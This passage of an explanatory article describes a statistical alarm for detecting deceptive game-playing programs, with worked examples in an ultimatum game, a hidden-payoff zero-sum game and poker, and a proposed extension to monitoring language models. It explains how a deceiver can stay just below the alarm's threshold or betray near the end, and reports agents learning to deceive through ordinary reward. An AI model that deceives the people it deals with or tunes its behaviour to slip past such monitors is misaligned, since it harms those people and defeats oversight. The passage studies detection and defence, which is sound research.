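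With favourable settings, the receiver gains about 0.1 a round from the alarm against one kind of deceiver and loses about 0.1 a round against a truly random sender. If the same settings could produce both figures, the alarm would be worthwhile only when deceivers were at least as common as random senders. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with an estimate of how well the observed behaviour fits each type. This could make the receiver's response less drastic, which might improve the balance.

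### Results in a game of opposed interests

The second test has a cheaper fallback. Chance picks one of two payoff tables, and the row player may know which one it is, but the column player does not. For 12 rounds, the row player picks top or bottom while the column player picks left, middle or right. They see each other's choices after each round, but learn their payoffs only at the end. The row player's payoffs are shown here, and the column player gets the opposite amounts:

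| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First table, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| First table, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Second table, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Second table, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the first table applies and the row player knows it. A level −1 row player assumes that the column player chooses at random, so it tends to play top, which averages 2, rather than bottom, which averages about 0.67. A level 0 column player infers from this that the first table applies and picks middle, so both get 0. A level 1 row player opens with bottom to suggest that the second table applies. The column player then picks left, and the row player gains 4. A level 2 column player expects this deception and picks right, so the row player loses 2 whenever it plays bottom.

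Alon and colleagues gave the alarm to the level 1 row player, whose trick had backfired. The payoffs were hidden, so the alarm could use only the column player's choices, which didn't look like those of a level 0 player. Once the alarm went off, the row player switched to minimax play. In the first table that means playing top, which can't do worse than 0, whereas bottom can lose 2. The column player's best reply to top was middle, and both players got 0.

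In this game the safe move is also the honest one, so the alarm ended the row player's deception as well as its losses. The level 0 column player needs protection more. It could limit its loss to 2 a round by always choosing right, compared with 4 when it falls for the trick. In a game of opposed interests, minimax play protects a player without punishing anyone, so a false alarm usually does less harm than in the ultimatum game.

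### What a deceiver can do about the alarm

A deceiver that can simulate the alarm can stay just below the level that sets it off. In the ultimatum game, the alarm encouraged the sender to learn a better but less profitable disguise, rather than reveal what it was. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the alarm can't detect a perfect imitation. But a sender that perfectly imitated a random one would have to make equally generous offers, so it would gain nothing from the disguise. Betrayal near the end of a game is harder to prevent, because by then the receiver has few offers left to refuse.

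A person could use a simple version of the alarm in poker. In the 100-chip example, a third of an equilibrium program's bets are bluffs, compared with half if the program bets every weak hand. Someone who expected equilibrium play would have to call and see the cards about 32 times before the difference exceeded two standard errors. The program could profit from the person's mistake until then. The alarm would rarely go off against a program that played at equilibrium, because the program would bluff as often as the person expected.

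Alon and colleagues also suggest using a similar alarm to protect people who talk to language models. It would compare a model's output with the output expected in that context, and could block people who use the model to manipulate others. The target would then be a user rather than an opponent, and may have no safe fallback like minimax play, short of ignoring the advice or ending the conversation. The proposal is untested, and someone would first have to decide what a normal answer looks like.

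### Whether removing the opponent model would be enough

Removing the program's model of the person seems simpler than any of these methods, and it works in Tic-tac-toe. A minimax program that chooses at random among equally good moves may still play one that a child answers wrongly, but it doesn't choose the move for that reason. In Go and chess, a program that plans only against a copy of itself has no reason to play a worse move to set a trap. It may be less able to recover from a bad position, though the odds matches don't show how much less.

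Removing a poker program's model of its opponent's beliefs stops only some of its bluffs. The program can no longer exploit a person who folds too often by bluffing with every weak hand. It gives up a small gain, but avoids a larger loss if the person has anticipated that strategy. It would still bluff as often as equilibrium play requires, and the person could still mistake a weak hand for a strong one.

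Removing the planner's model of its opponent's beliefs can even make misleading moves more common. In the war game, a weak signaller that recognised a suspicious target would always retreat, but an equilibrium signaller sometimes defends.

Removing the belief model also does not stop a program from learning to mislead people through ordinary reward. The signaller in the war game learned to deceive without a belief model. In a general-purpose language model, the ability to predict how people will react is probably mixed up with the abilities that let it explain things clearly or answer politely, so a designer would have to locate what helps it deceive before removing that alone.
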